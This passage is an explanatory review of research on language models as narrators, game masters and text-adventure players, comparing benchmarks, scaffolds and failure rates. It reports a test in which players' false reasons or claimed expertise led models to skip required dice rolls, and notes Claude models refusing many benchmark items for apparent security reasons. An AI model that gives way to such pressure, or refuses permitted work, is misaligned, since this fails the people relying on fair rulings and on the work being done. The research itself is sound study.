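or about 4.2% a turn. With this risk and a limit of 100 turns, the average run would last

(1 − (1 − h)¹⁰⁰) / h ≈ 23 turns.

The actual average was 32.9 turns, so the risk can't have been constant. Even if all 58 failed runs had lasted until turn 20, they would account for only 1,160 of the roughly 3,290 turns that GPT-5.2 played. That leaves about 2,130 turns for the other 42 runs, or about 51 each. Runs that survived the first 20 turns therefore lasted at least another 31 on average, compared with about 23 under a constant risk. The real figure is probably higher, because many of the failed runs must have ended well before turn 20.

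Some films may be much harder to narrate than others, so models fail early on the hard ones and only the easy ones remain. Alternatively, the risk of failure may fall during a run, perhaps because the story settles into a scene where little changes. GPT-5.2 got through only one of the 13 plot steps in its 73 turns of *Iron Man*, which fits the second explanation. Each model narrated each film only once in the main experiment, so the results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Running the same film ten times would help, since a model should fail early nearly every time if the film is simply hard.

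In either case, the results don't show GPT-5.2 getting worse as the story goes on. The average risk of failure among surviving runs went down. The risk could still rise within some stories, if the hard ones failed early and their loss lowered the average enough to hide it.

### How much is the player to blame?

A narrator might do much better with a player who isn't trying to cause trouble. Ma and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini as narrator, replacing the difficult player with one who stayed in character and followed the story. They ran each condition 100 times and used a different auditor, GPT-5.4-mini, for both.

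| | Difficult player | Cooperative player |
|---|---|---|
| Average turns | 22 | 46 |
| Runs that reached turn 100 | 3 | 19 |
| Runs with a fact conflict | 60 | 56 |
| Runs with a broken commitment | 26 | 9 |
| Runs that ignored the player | 13 | 18 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that difficult players make the task harder but are not the only reason it is hard. They are right, because 81 of the 100 cooperative runs still ended in a conflict. But the player matters more than it appears from the table, because the cooperative runs had twice as many turns in which to go wrong. The numbers of runs ending with a fact conflict were similar, at 60 and 56, but the rate per 1,000 turns was about 27 with difficult players and 12 with cooperative ones. The rate for broken commitments fell from about 12 to 2 when the player cooperated. The rate for ignoring the player also fell, from about 6 to 4, although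 the number of runs with that problem rose.

For this model, a cooperative player cut the risk per turn by more than half. The reduction might be smaller for GPT-5.2, because it already held up better against the difficult player.

Stories written without a player also provide some evidence. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had models write complete stories from 2,000 prompts, then used another model, o4-mini, to look for contradictions. GPT-5's stories averaged about 9,000 words and 0.09 detected contradictions, or about one for every eleven stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5's stories were about the same length and averaged 0.37 detected contradictions.

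GPT-5's rate works out to about one contradiction in 88,000 words. With the difficult player, GPT-5.2 had 40 runs with a fact conflict in roughly 3,290 turns of at most 150 words, or one in 12,000 words or fewer. Some of this sevenfold gap must come from the method. Ma and colleagues' auditor compared a short reply with an explicit list of facts, which is much easier than finding two incompatible sentences in a 9,000-word story, so o4-mini probably missed more contradictions. The models also differ, and a model writing alone, unlike a game master with a player, can avoid situations that would be hard to keep consistent.

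### Three explanations

Ma and colleagues give three reasons for the failures. Language models have no built-in record of the world state, so they have to work it out again from the conversation on every turn. Training them to predict the next word doesn't specifically penalise contradictions in fluent text. They also tend to give way when a player's claim conflicts with an established fact.

The lack of a record can't be the whole explanation, because the software in NCP-Bench gave the narrator the current ledger on every turn. The ledger placed Dallas on the bridge, but the narrator still put him in the doorway, so a model can evidently fail to use a fact it has been given. A system with extra memory also had fact conflicts in nearly as many runs as plain GPT-4o-mini (59 against 60).

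Losing the record does cause errors in other set-ups. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) describes a novel that a model wrote chapter by chapter from a summary it kept revising. A magic stone sings whenever its owner meets another of the chosen heroes, as it did in chapters 2 and 3. By chapter 8, the summary described the stone as pulsing and humming, and as never having sung for its owner. The model then wrote that the stone was singing for the first time since an earlier event, which contradicted both chapters. The summary was over 2,600 words long by then, so it had room for the fact, but the model had gradually reworded the fact until its meaning changed.

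None of the experiments tests the explanation based on training, which would require comparing models trained in different ways. That explanation also doesn't explain much by itself, since all six narrators learned by predicting text but lasted from 3 to 33 turns on average.

Comparing the players partly tests whether narrators fail because they accommodate the player. If narrators give way under pressure, they should do better without it, and they did. However, the difficult player also acted more strangely, which makes a world harder to track even for a narrator who never gives way. Moreover, in two of the four failure types, the narrator overrules the player rather than accommodating them, as when one made Bond's suspects disappear.

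*Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaner test, based on a tabletop game of horror and investigation. It tested 22 models on whether they could tell when an action needed a dice roll. Each model received a description of the true situation and the player's statement, so it had nothing to remember. Each action came in four versions. The player simply stated the action ("I try to climb the wall"), claimed to be an expert climber, left out the danger, or gave a logical-sounding reason that changed nothing, such as that the bricks' rough edges would make the climb easy. Experienced game masters checked that the actions marked as needing a roll really did.

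| Model | Errors with a plain statement | Errors with a false reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.7% | 19.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| Average of all 22 models | 3.6% | 17.1% |

Nearly all the errors favoured the player. The models skipped 9.3% of the required rolls but demanded an unnecessary one in only 0.08% of cases, although the actions that needed no roll were very routine. Players could also sometimes avoid a required roll by claiming expertise, with an average error rate of 9.6%. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5, though GPT-5.5 did better than both.

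This is good evidence that models accommodate players, since the situation stayed the same and only the wording changed. The exact rates depend heavily on which of three language models wrote the test cases. The 22 models tested made errors on 17% of the cases by Gemini 3.5 Flash but only 2% of those by GPT-5.4. Part of that gap exists because Gemini's situations were harder, causing more errors even with plain statements. Each case was also a single decision, so the experiment can't show how often a narrator would give in over a whole evening, when a player can try again after every refusal.

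### Newer models

The best evidence on how well OpenAI's newer models, from GPT-5.2 (December 2025) to GPT-6, track a world comes from *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark tested 20 models on predicting a simulated environment's exact response to an action, given the history of the interaction up to that point. A program had already carried out each action, so the right answer was known. Of the 1,632 items, 334 came from games, and most of the others involved software, business tools, mathematics and science.

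GPT-6 Astra got 49.6% of the items right, followed by Grok 4.6 with 28.1% and GPT-5.5 with 25.2%. Several Claude models scored lower than they might have because they refused many items, apparently for security reasons, and each refusal counted as a failure.

In one game, the player tried to craft an item after using up a quota. Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the attempt would succeed, but the game didn't allow it. The prediction made sense for that action alone, but it didn't account for the limit the game had set eleven turns earlier. The cellar door opening for Ines was the same kind of error.

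The models did worst when an action affected something that wasn't mentioned, as when cutting a rope also brings down the chandelier. They got 43% of items right when the action changed nothing, 27% when it changed only what was mentioned, and 5% when it changed other things too. They got 11% right when the answer depended on something more than 40 turns back, against 42% for more recent events. But the items with long histories were also more complicated, so forgetting may not explain the gap. When Saban and colleagues compared items built from the same template, the gap disappeared, although nearly all of the long items in that comparison reached back no more than about 300 turns.

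In one of the harder items, a request needs enough weighted votes to pass, and the weights depend on a number that changes 49 times over 720 turns without ever appearing in the text. GPT-6 Astra worked out that the number was 89 and approved the request, while Grok 4.6 arrived at 262 and refused it. Grok's weights and decision followed correctly from 262, so it understood the rules but had lost track of the world. No player was pushing it toward that mistake. This result supports the first of Ma and colleagues' explanations better than their own experiment does, because here the model had to reconstruct the state from the history.

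Given its large lead, GPT-6 Astra would probably also keep a narrated world consistent for longer than GPT-5.2. It is hard to say how much longer. A GlobeBench item fails if any value in the answer is wrong, which is a stricter standard than a reader would apply to a story. But the history in each item is always correct, while a narrator has to continue from its own earlier replies, including any mistakes the player may have noticed.

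## Does it help to let software hold the rules and the record?

A program can keep an exact count of a goblin's health and roll dice fairly. Many developers therefore surround a language model with a **scaffold**, software that stores the world state, applies the rules, summarises earlier play or checks the model's replies. A scaffold can rule out some mistakes, such as made-up dice rolls, but the model sometimes fails to act on the information it gets.

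*A Dungeon Master as a long-horizon agent*, a newsletter post by a developer who built such a system, gives the usual reason for building one: chat models can run a scene convincingly for a modest number of turns but then lose track of the facts and the rules.

### One attack, from the player's words to the dice

D20 Adventures is a free game that follows the fifth-edition rules of Dungeons & Dragons, with a language model as game master. The same project runs D20 Bench, a test of how well different models do that job. D20 Bench's *Inspire and Thrust* shows one turn in full. Armed men are guarding a warehouse, and a thug with a cudgel is facing a hero named Branka. It is the turn of Ilya, a bard:

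1. The player writes that Ilya sings a quick verse to put heart into Branka, then thrusts a rapier at the thug.
2. The software puts together a prompt of about 29,000 characters. It contains the scene, the author's notes on the encounter, the latest events, Ilya's skills and equipment, and a long list of rules for making rulings.
3. The model replies in a fixed format that a program can read. It should report an attack on the thug with the rapier. It should also recognise the verse as Bardic Inspiration, a bard's power to encourage an ally, which the rules allow in the same turn as an attack.
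4. The game's code converts the reply into its own record of the turn.
5. The game adds Ilya's bonus and rolls the dice. The prompt tells the model to "never work out a number yourself".

In the test, a program compares the model's ruling with the right one. The model also fails if it adds a second power that the player didn't use, or sets a difficulty other than 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30.

In this arrangement, the model handles the part that needs language. No programmer could list every sentence a player might use to invoke Bardic Inspiration, but a model can recognise one it has never seen. The software does the arithmetic and rolls the dice, which matters because a model that supplied its own rolls could pick whatever number suited the story or pleased the player.

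*DungeonBench* (2026), a test of tactics in Dungeons & Dragons fights, divides the work differently. Its simulator works out every legal option before the model sees the situation. The model can look up how a spell or ability works, but it must choose its final answer from the list of options. This prevents illegal moves, such as attacking an enemy out of reach, but it also rules out improvised ones, such as cutting down a chandelier, unless a programmer has included them. *Zork* has the same limitation, which is more acceptable in a test of tactics than in a game where players improvise.

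Some systems use a separate referee. Isekai World's *Dungeon Mind*, the documentation for one commercial system, describes a storytelling model that calls a referee whenever an action needs a dice roll or changes a character's statistics. The referee checks that the action is valid, rolls a twenty-sided die, applies the rules and submits the result. The weak point is that the system relies on the storytelling model to call the referee. If Ines tries to open the cellar door and the model doesn't classify the outcome as uncertain, the door will open without a check.

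A stored world state can also replace the model's memory. A developer who blogs as Mnehmos connected Claude to a game engine with 135 tools and a database of every character, item, quest and fight. Claude then played a whole fight as the game master and all four heroes. It had no memory between tool calls, so it had to look up the situation each time.

Summaries of past play are easier to set up, because they don't need a database or a list of what might matter, but they lose details. In the novel about the singing stone, the model kept rewording its own summary until it no longer mentioned that the stone had sung.

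### Ten turns of fighting with a full set of tools

*Setting the DC* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave models a rules engine and tested how well they used it. Its simulator, D&D Agents, covers only combat, with language models playing the game master, four heroes and the monsters. Each scenario combined one of three fights from a published adventure with a set of four characters and a low, medium or high power level, according to Live Science's *How well can AI and humans work together?* The 27 scenarios lasted ten turns each. One of the three fights is the goblin ambush that Griffin adapted for his podcast.

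ScienceBlog's *What Happens When ChatGPT Rolls the Dungeons & Dragons Dice* describes a system in which the model has more to do than in D20 Adventures. On a monster's turn, the model looks up the current state, moves the monster if necessary, and checks whether anything blocks a ranged attack. It calls one function to roll the attack and others to apply the damage, adjusted for any resistance the target has. Then it checks temporary conditions, resets whatever the monster can use again, and ends the turn. Each step is a separate call with its own inputs, so the researchers could see exactly where a turn went wrong.

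They scored six things:

- **Function usage:** did the model call the right tools?
- **Parameter fidelity:** did it give them the right inputs, such as the correct target?
- **Acting quality:** did the characters stay in role and sound different from each other?
- **Tactical optimality:** were the choices sensible in a fight?
- **State tracking:** did the model keep track of health, positions and conditions?
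- **Function efficiency:** did it avoid looking up the same thing twice?

Claude 3.5 Haiku did best on most measures, with GPT-4o close behind and DeepSeek-V3 well back. All three date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about models from late 2026. (UC San Diego's announcement, *From Chatbots to Dice Rolls*, and Live Science call the second model GPT-4. ScienceBlog and Semafor name GPT-4o, which is probably right given the age of the other two models.) The researchers also tried an open model with 120 billion parameters, but it couldn't produce a valid fight.

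Claude made mistakes about the state of the game in 1% of its actions and DeepSeek in 4.3%. A fight contains many actions, so even low error rates matter. If errors were independent, 40 consecutive actions would contain no mistakes about 67% of the time at Claude's rate (0.99⁴⁰) and 17% of the time at DeepSeek's (0.957⁴⁰).

Even with a perfect record, models sometimes ignored answers they had just looked up. Some checked whether an attack was allowed, learned that it wasn't, and attempted it anyway. Others looked up an enemy's health, found that the enemy was already dead, and still didn't switch to a living one. NCP-Bench's narrators made the same kind of mistake when they contradicted a ledger they could see. Unlike a ledger, a rules engine can block an illegal attack, so the model loses a turn but the world stays consistent.

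Models also made more errors about health and position as the conversation grew longer, which Petrova (2026), in *Researchers are using Dungeons & Dragons to find the breaking points*, reports as evidence that they have trouble keeping an accurate picture over time. The errors may also have increased because fights get more complicated. By the eighth turn, a model may have to track three bodies, a poisoned cleric and a wizard who has moved twice, none of which it had to track on the first turn. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could start a model in the middle of a complicated fight with no history. If it made just as many mistakes, the length of the conversation wouldn't be the cause.

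The tactics score is also flawed because it doesn't reward saving spells and abilities for later fights. Claude used them up more freely than the other models, particularly in harder fights, and won more efficiently as a result. Live Science points out that isolated fights give players little reason to save anything. In a full adventure, a wizard played this way might reach the next room with no spells left.

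Good acting and good tactics sometimes conflicted. A goblin's unprompted taunt, "Heh — shiny man's gonna bleed!", did no harm, but paladins stepped into the line of fire while giving heroic speeches. This is harder to judge, because it lowers the score for tactics, but a human player might well have a vain paladin do the same, and the other players would enjoy it.

### Does reasoning produce better commands?

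A rules engine is useful only if the model can write commands that the engine accepts. Delafuente, Honraopatil and Martin (2025) tested this in *Does Reasoning Help LLM Agents Play Dungeons and Dragons?* with Avrae, a program for playing Dungeons & Dragons in the chat service Discord. When a player types `!attack longbow -t WY1`, for example, Avrae makes the attack on the target WY1 and updates its record of the fight.

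The researchers took 4,071 situations from real games. Each included the current player's health, weapons and spells, the state of everyone else in the fight, and the recent conversation. They gave the situations to two 8-billion-parameter models built on Meta's Llama 3.1. One is an ordinary model trained to follow instructions, and the other is a version that DeepSeek trained to reason at length before answering.

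Both models got the form of the command right at least 98% of the time. They were less reliable at naming an attack or spell that the character had and a target that was present. The table gives the percentage of commands that named both correctly, for five versions of the instructions.

| Instructions | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| How to attack, with one example; reason step by step | 55 | 45 |
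| How to attack and cast spells, using what the character has, with examples; reason step by step | 87 | 72 |
| The same, without "reason step by step" | 92 | 74 |
| The same detail, without examples; reason step by step | 87 | 74 |
| How to attack only, without examples; reason step by step | 62 | 48 |

The ordinary model beat the reasoning model every time, and it did best without instructions to reason. It also finished the whole set in just over three hours, while the reasoning model took nearly nine.

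Reasoning went wrong in one case, where a badly hurt witch called Cressida had a dagger and 18 spells. The human player cast one of the spells. The reasoning model inferred from the longbow example in its instructions that the user might want an attack, so it chose the dagger. The ordinary model chose a healing spell but used the wrong word for the command.

This is weak evidence against reasoning in general. Delafuente and colleagues note that step-by-step reasoning tends to hurt models below about 10 billion parameters, and current reasoning models are far more capable. The comparison between the two models also can't separate the effect of reasoning from everything else that DeepSeek's training changed. Removing "reason step by step" is a cleaner test, and the ordinary model's improvement from 87% to 92% is too large to be chance with 4,071 situations. However, the printed instructions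 for that test differ in one other detail, a short explanation of the attack example.

More importantly, the test doesn't measure whether the move was a good one. A command to cast a fire spell on the party's own cleric would pass if the character knew the spell and the cleric was there. Reasoning is most likely to help with choosing a target or deciding whether to heal or fight, but those choices didn't affect the score. The researchers also measured how closely each command matched the human player's, but players usually have many sensible options, so a low match is weak evidence of a bad move.

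The instructions made a bigger difference than the choice of model. Better instructions raised the ordinary model's score by up to 37 percentage points and the reasoning model's by up to 29, while the two models never differed by more than 18 points.

### Good rulings and unfinished adventures

Much newer models have no trouble with most single rulings. D20 Bench's *Independent Analysis of AI Game Masters* had results for nine models in early December 2026. Each model makes 48 separate rulings, such as the one about Ilya's attack, and runs five scripted adventures. It does all of this three times, for 144 rulings and 15 adventure runs. A program does all the marking. The table gives the percentage of adventure runs that reached their ending cleanly, followed by the percentage of rulings of each type that were correct.

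| Model | Adventures | Combat | Spells | Other rules | Refusing the impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 93 | 100 | 89 | 94 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 87 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 100 |
| Qwen4 Max | 73 | 100 | 94 | 97 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73 | 97 | 92 | 91 | 97 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73 | 69 | 75 | 85 | 82 |
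| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 60 | 100 | 89 | 91 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53 | 69 | 94 | 85 | 92 |

Six of the nine models got every combat ruling right and refused every impossible request, including attempts to use equipment the character didn't own, like the bazooka in AI Dungeon. Models have clearly improved since then, but this test is also easier because the model sees a list of the character's equipment and the player asks only once. AI Dungeon gave in on the second try. The six models might get different scores if the player kept asking or offered worthless reasons like those Chen and colleagues used.

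Running an adventure is harder than making rulings, and good rulings evidently aren't enough. Qwen4 Max got 141 of its 144 rulings right and GPT-6 Luna only 112, yet both finished 11 of 15 adventures cleanly. With so few runs that could be a coincidence, but Gemini 4 Hydrogen also ruled well and finished only nine.

The notes for the warehouse scene suggest why. Alaric, the leader of the guards, may surrender once he is badly hurt. If he does, he must never pick up his sword again. If the fight is still going at the end of the third round, a crash outside interrupts it. Nobody attacks after that, and the scene must end a round later with every hero running towards the screams. A model can judge Ilya's attack correctly without keeping track of any of this, but to finish the adventure it has to count rounds, remember a surrender and end the scene at the right time. The dice and combat rules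 don't enforce these commitments, which are like those in NCP-Bench.

The published figures show that D20 Bench's single score is a plain average of the adventure percentage and the overall ruling percentage. The 15 adventure runs therefore count as much as the 144 rulings, and one run is worth nearly ten rulings. Grok 4.7 comes first with 95, ahead of Gemini 4 Neon with 93, because it finished one more adventure run, even though it got four fewer rulings right. A lead that depends on one run is too small to show which model is the better game master.

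D20 Bench is also built on its maker's own game. The adventures, instructions and tests all belong to the same project, which the maker describes in D20 Adventures' *About*. The maker can rewrite an instruction that models keep misreading, which is sensible when developing a game but can raise scores without any model getting better. The instructions could also suit some models more than others. The results show no obvious advantage for Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, even though the desktop version of the game uses either Claude or OpenAI's Codex as game master. Grok and Gemini take the top two places, and OpenAI's only entry so far, the inexpensive GPT-6 Luna, is second from last.

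### Better memory for the plot, worse attention to the player

None of these experiments compares a model with a scaffold to the same model without one. Ma and colleagues made this comparison on a small scale with NCP-Bench, their test based on film plots. They ran GPT-4o-mini as the narrator of all 100 stories, first by itself and then inside HiAgent, a memory system published in 2025. HiAgent has the model divide its task into smaller goals, then replaces the detailed record of each finished goal with a summary so the model has less to read.

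| | GPT-4o-mini alone | With HiAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Average turns | 22 | 30 |
| Runs with a fact conflict | 60 | 59 |
| Runs with a broken commitment | 26 | 4 |
| Runs that ignored the player | 13 | 38 |
| Runs that reached turn 100 | 3 | 3 |
| Runs that met every achievement | 2 | 0 |

HiAgent nearly eliminated broken commitments, such as a villain revealed too soon. But the narrator ignored the player's action in almost three times as many runs.

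Runs with HiAgent lasted longer, so the rate per turn is a fairer comparison. Per 1,000 turns, broken commitments fell from about 12 to 1.3 and fact conflicts fell from 27 to 20, but ignored actions rose from 6 to 13. Overall, the chance that a run would end in a conflict on any given turn fell by about a quarter. The memory system helped, but the narrator ignored the player's actions more often, which offset much of the benefit.

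Ma and colleagues think the summaries cause the problem. A summary replaces specific actions with general descriptions, so the narrator can more easily lose track of what the player was trying to do. Suppose Ines wedges a chair under the handle of her bedroom door, and the summary records only that she "made her room safe". If the narrator then has the innkeeper walk in, it has accidentally undone her plan. The plot's commitments don't lose detail in this way because the narrator receives them in full on every turn.

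This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and it has a gap. The auditor checks each reply against the player's latest action, which shouldn't have been summarised yet. HiAgent may instead make the narrator concentrate on its own goals. HiAgent's designers built it for tasks in which a model works alone towards an objective, such as solving a puzzle. A game master with a firm plan might well start to override a player who keeps interfering. But if the narrator had been pushing its own plan, it should have got further through the plot with HiAgent, and it didn't.

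Keeping HiAgent's goals but adding the player's exact words from the last ten turns could help show whether the summaries or the goals made the narrator ignore the player. If the narrator then stopped doing so, the summaries were the problem. Otherwise, the goals would be the more likely cause. CriticaLLM's players had a similar complaint about a scaffold that put the plot ahead of their choices.

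### Is it the model's score or the scaffold's?

When a model plays inside a scaffold, the result depends on both, so comparing results from different scaffolds could be misleading. In Delafuente and colleagues' tests, the reasoning model scored lower than the ordinary model under all five sets of instructions. But if one laboratory reported only the ordinary model's score with the worst instructions, 55%, and another reported only the reasoning model's score with the best, 74%, a reader would conclude that the reasoning model was much better at the task.

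D20 Bench and D&D Agents solve that problem by using the same scaffold for every model, but their rankings may not hold for other scaffolds. A model that chooses good tactics but often gives a tool the wrong target would do badly in D&D Agents. That weakness might never show in *DungeonBench*, because the simulator lists the legal targets in advance. A model also shouldn't get credit for avoiding errors that the software rules out, such as making up dice rolls when the game rolls the dice.

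For someone choosing a game master for an actual game, the combined score is the useful one, because players will meet the combination. To learn about the model, researchers have to vary the two separately. The simplest design uses at least two models, each with and without the scaffold, against the same players. If S is the score of model m, the scaffold's contribution is

Δ(m) = S(m, with scaffold) − S(m, without scaffold)

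If Δ is large for a weak model and close to zero for a strong one, the strong model could already do what the scaffold does. If Δ is similar for both, the scaffold supplies something neither model has.

The HiAgent experiment gives Δ for only one model, a small one from 2024, and the result might be worse for a stronger model. GPT-5.2 would gain less from HiAgent and lose more, because it broke the fewest commitments in NCP-Bench but ignored the player most often.

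## How well do models pursue goals as players in text worlds?

When an ordinary program runs the world and the language model only plays, the cellar door at the country inn stays locked however the player words the request. The program tracks the exact state of the world, so if the model acts as though it has the key when it doesn't and types "unlock door", the command fails. The program also records whether Ines is in the cellar, so nobody has to judge whether the player succeeded.

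The player's main difficulty is working out what to do. Interactive fiction usually gives the player a place and some objects but no list of tasks. *Zork I* begins in a field next to a boarded-up white house, and the player discovers the dungeon underneath only by exploring. Even a player with a clear final goal has to find the smaller goals that lead to it.

Models were bad at pursuing goals in text worlds in 2025, when none of the 22 in the largest test could finish a classic text adventure without hints. The best models of late 2026 do much better, though most of the evidence comes from games in which they could keep notes or write their own tools.

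### Twenty-five games from the 1980s

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 25 games by Infocom, the company that published *Zork*. One of these games can take a person more than 30 hours and hundreds of exact commands.

At each step, the model reads the program's latest description and the full history of the game, then writes a short explanation of its strategy and one command. A run ends after 500 steps or when the model finishes the game. The model has no notepad, map or other outside tool, because Phan and colleagues wanted to measure the model alone. It can return to any earlier step with a "restore" command, much as people reload a saved game after a risky move.

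The instructions tell the model to finish the game. They include the maximum score and the text of the leaflets and other items that came in the original box, since some puzzles are impossible without that text.

Each model plays every game without hints and again with Infocom's official hint booklets. The hints are often cryptic and don't amount to a walkthrough. For the dam in *Zork I*, they reveal that the player needs a wrench to turn a bolt and must first activate a panel. The model still has to find the wrench and bring it to the dam.

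Phan and colleagues measured progress with checkpoints, which are puzzles and events that a player must get through to finish. They didn't use the games' own points because Infocom often awarded these for exploring, and a player can finish *Moonmist* without earning them all. If P_g is the highest percentage of checkpoints that a model reaches at any time in game g, its overall score is the average over the N = 25 games:

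Average progress = (1/N) × (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N)

A model keeps credit for a checkpoint even if it later dies or restores an earlier position. The table gives results for eight of the 22 models, all now superseded.

| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Games finished with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 3 |
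| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9% | 42.1% | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8% | 7.7% | 0 |

Similarly, no agent completed every game in *TALES* (2025), another collection of text games that includes *Zork I*, even though the models' training data probably covered many of the games.

The hints nearly doubled GPT-5's progress, adding 32 points. Most of that gain probably came from puzzles that GPT-5 couldn't solve by itself, because a hint can explain what an object is for but not where the player left it. The hints helped weak models much less, which suggests that applying a cryptic hint to the current situation is a separate skill.

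When Phan and colleagues extended the limit to 800 steps, GPT-5's progress without hints rose only from 37.8% to 41.2%. It had gained an average of 7.6 points per 100 steps up to step 500, but gained only about 1.1 per 100 after that, so it was evidently stuck rather than just slow. GPT-5 mini benefited more from the extra steps, going from 15.9% to 21.1%, an improvement of about a third.

### The matchbook and the cliff

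As the history grew, sometimes to more than 100,000 tokens by the end of a run, models made more false claims about what they had done, such as having picked up an object that was still lying in another room. In *Zork I*, they recalled dropping a matchbook in the Studio when they had dropped it in the Atlantis Room. The correct location was still in their context. A player who makes this mistake looks in the wrong room and may conclude that somebody has taken the matchbook.

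Models had similar trouble with navigation. In *Wishbringer*, the player climbs a cliff through a series of moves. To get back down later, the player only has to reverse the order of the moves and the direction of each one, so "north, up, east" becomes "west, down, south". Most models couldn't do this reliably, although their moves on the way up were in the history. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025), a blog post by the same researchers, adds that every leading model struggled in the maze in *Zork I*. Models also walked in circles and, as the history grew, tended to repeat old actions when they needed to try something new.

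The software may have made planning harder by discarding the model's longer reasoning and keeping only each command and its short explanation in the history. A model that worked out a six-step plan but mentioned only the next step would have had to work out the rest again. Models forgot their secret word in Hangman for the same reason. The lost reasoning can't explain the matchbook or the cliff, though, because the history kept every command and description.

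### A ring for the captain

An Infocom game mostly checks what the player does with objects. CrucibleBench's *Old Worlds for New Agents*, a 2026 project by independent researchers, tests whether a model can get what it needs from other characters. It uses a small MUD (multi-user dungeon), a kind of text world that many people shared over the early internet, but here the model is the only player.

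The world has 12 rooms, 14 items, seven types of command and four characters. Each character has trust and suspicion levels from 0 to 100, which change with what the player says and does. Blunt questions raise suspicion. If the player takes an item or earns someone's trust, the change lasts for the rest of the run.

The model has 50 turns to achieve a social objective, such as gaining the trust of the town's Watch or identifying a character in disguise. The model knows the objective, which is hidden from the characters, and has to work out how to achieve it. Thirteen models played 50 runs each.

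In one run, GPT-5.4 had to win over the Watch in the town of Middleham. It picked up a signet ring in the barracks on turn 6. On the next turn, it told the captain, Ser Alarik, that it had found a ring and wanted to return it properly. It asked whether the ring was his, and he warmed slightly. GPT-5.4 gave him the ring on turn 8, and he warmed again. On turn 14, it reminded him of the ring, said it meant to serve lawfully, and asked him to recommend it for the Watch. His trust was at 75, exactly the level required, and he agreed.

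GPT-5.4 used the ring to do the captain a favour before asking for one. It could easily have ignored the ring or kept it, and no one had told it that the ring would help.

OLMo 3.1 32B, a much smaller open model, had the same objective in another run. On turn 4 it greeted a guard, and the game replied that nobody by that name was there. It tried again on turn 5 and got the same reply. On turn 17 it asked a crystal for help. It eventually found the captain but spent its last 15 turns talking to him without success.

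The models' success rates were:

| Model | Runs that achieved the objective |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 40% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34% |
| Grok 4 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 4% |

With 50 independent runs, a rate of 68% would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The true margin is wider, because each model played only five versions of the world for each objective and repeated each one five times. GPT-5.4's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 is too large to be due to chance, but most of the differences in the middle of the table could be due to chance. There were only two objectives, so a model could score 50% by always achieving one and never the other. A language model classifies the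 player's dialogue, so the results depend on how accurately it does so, more than a count of checkpoints would.

### Three kinds of failure that a program can count

CrucibleBench defines three types of failure that a program can find in the record of a run:

- **Dialogue looping** means using the "talk" command on the same character at least eight times in one run.
- **Wrong-room interaction** means trying to talk to someone who isn't there.
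- **Exploration paralysis** means visiting no more than two rooms in at least 20 turns, or using the "look" command five times in a row.

In CrucibleBench, the most common failure for every model was dialogue looping, which means repeating a failed approach to a conversation. It occurred in 14% to 66% of runs among the leading models. Wrong-room interaction was rare in the leading models except Grok 4, which did it in 12% of runs. Exploration paralysis mainly affected OLMo.

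The rule for looping is crude because it counts how often the model talks to someone, regardless of what it says. A patient player might need eight different conversations to win the captain's trust. A model that succeeds on turn 14 has also had fewer turns to reach eight conversations than one still trying on turn 50, so looping may partly be a result of failure rather than its cause. A better rule would require the later messages to resemble the earlier ones and the captain's trust to have stopped rising.

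CrucibleBench treats talking to an absent character as a sign that the model has lost track of the world. That would be true if the model had seen the captain leave. But OLMo may have assumed that a town must have guards and tried to talk to one it had never seen, in which case it hadn't forgotten anything.

### Why is the player still outside the cellar?

Suppose a program runs the country inn, and a model playing Ines keeps typing "open cellar door" without success. There are at least three possible causes:

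- **Lost state:** the model believes that Ines has the key, although she left it in the kitchen ten turns ago.
- **A poor plan:** it knows that she has no key, but it can think of nothing better than pulling harder, and it never considers following the drops of wax.
- **Failure to change a plan:** it starts with a sensible idea, such as asking the innkeeper to open the door, but keeps going back to him after he has explained that he can't.

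Losing track of the game state, planning poorly, and sticking to a failing plan can all result in the same percentage of completed checkpoints, but they need different remedies. A map or an inventory would help with lost state. A model with a poor plan needs better reasoning or a hint, and one that sticks to a failing plan needs some way to detect that it isn't making progress. Jordan (2025) points out that few studies of interactive fiction measure failures in enough detail to distinguish them.

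TextQuests can partly isolate poor plans, because its hints supply ideas but no record of the world. It provides weaker evidence about changing a plan. Phan and colleagues also ran some models without the "restore" command, which lowered the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by more than 10 points, but that of Grok 3 mini by only 6. Stronger models evidently made better use of the chance to go back and try something else. However, restoring also rescues a player who has died. No version of the test gives the model a correct map and inventory, so someone has to read the transcripts to find where a model lost track of the game's state.

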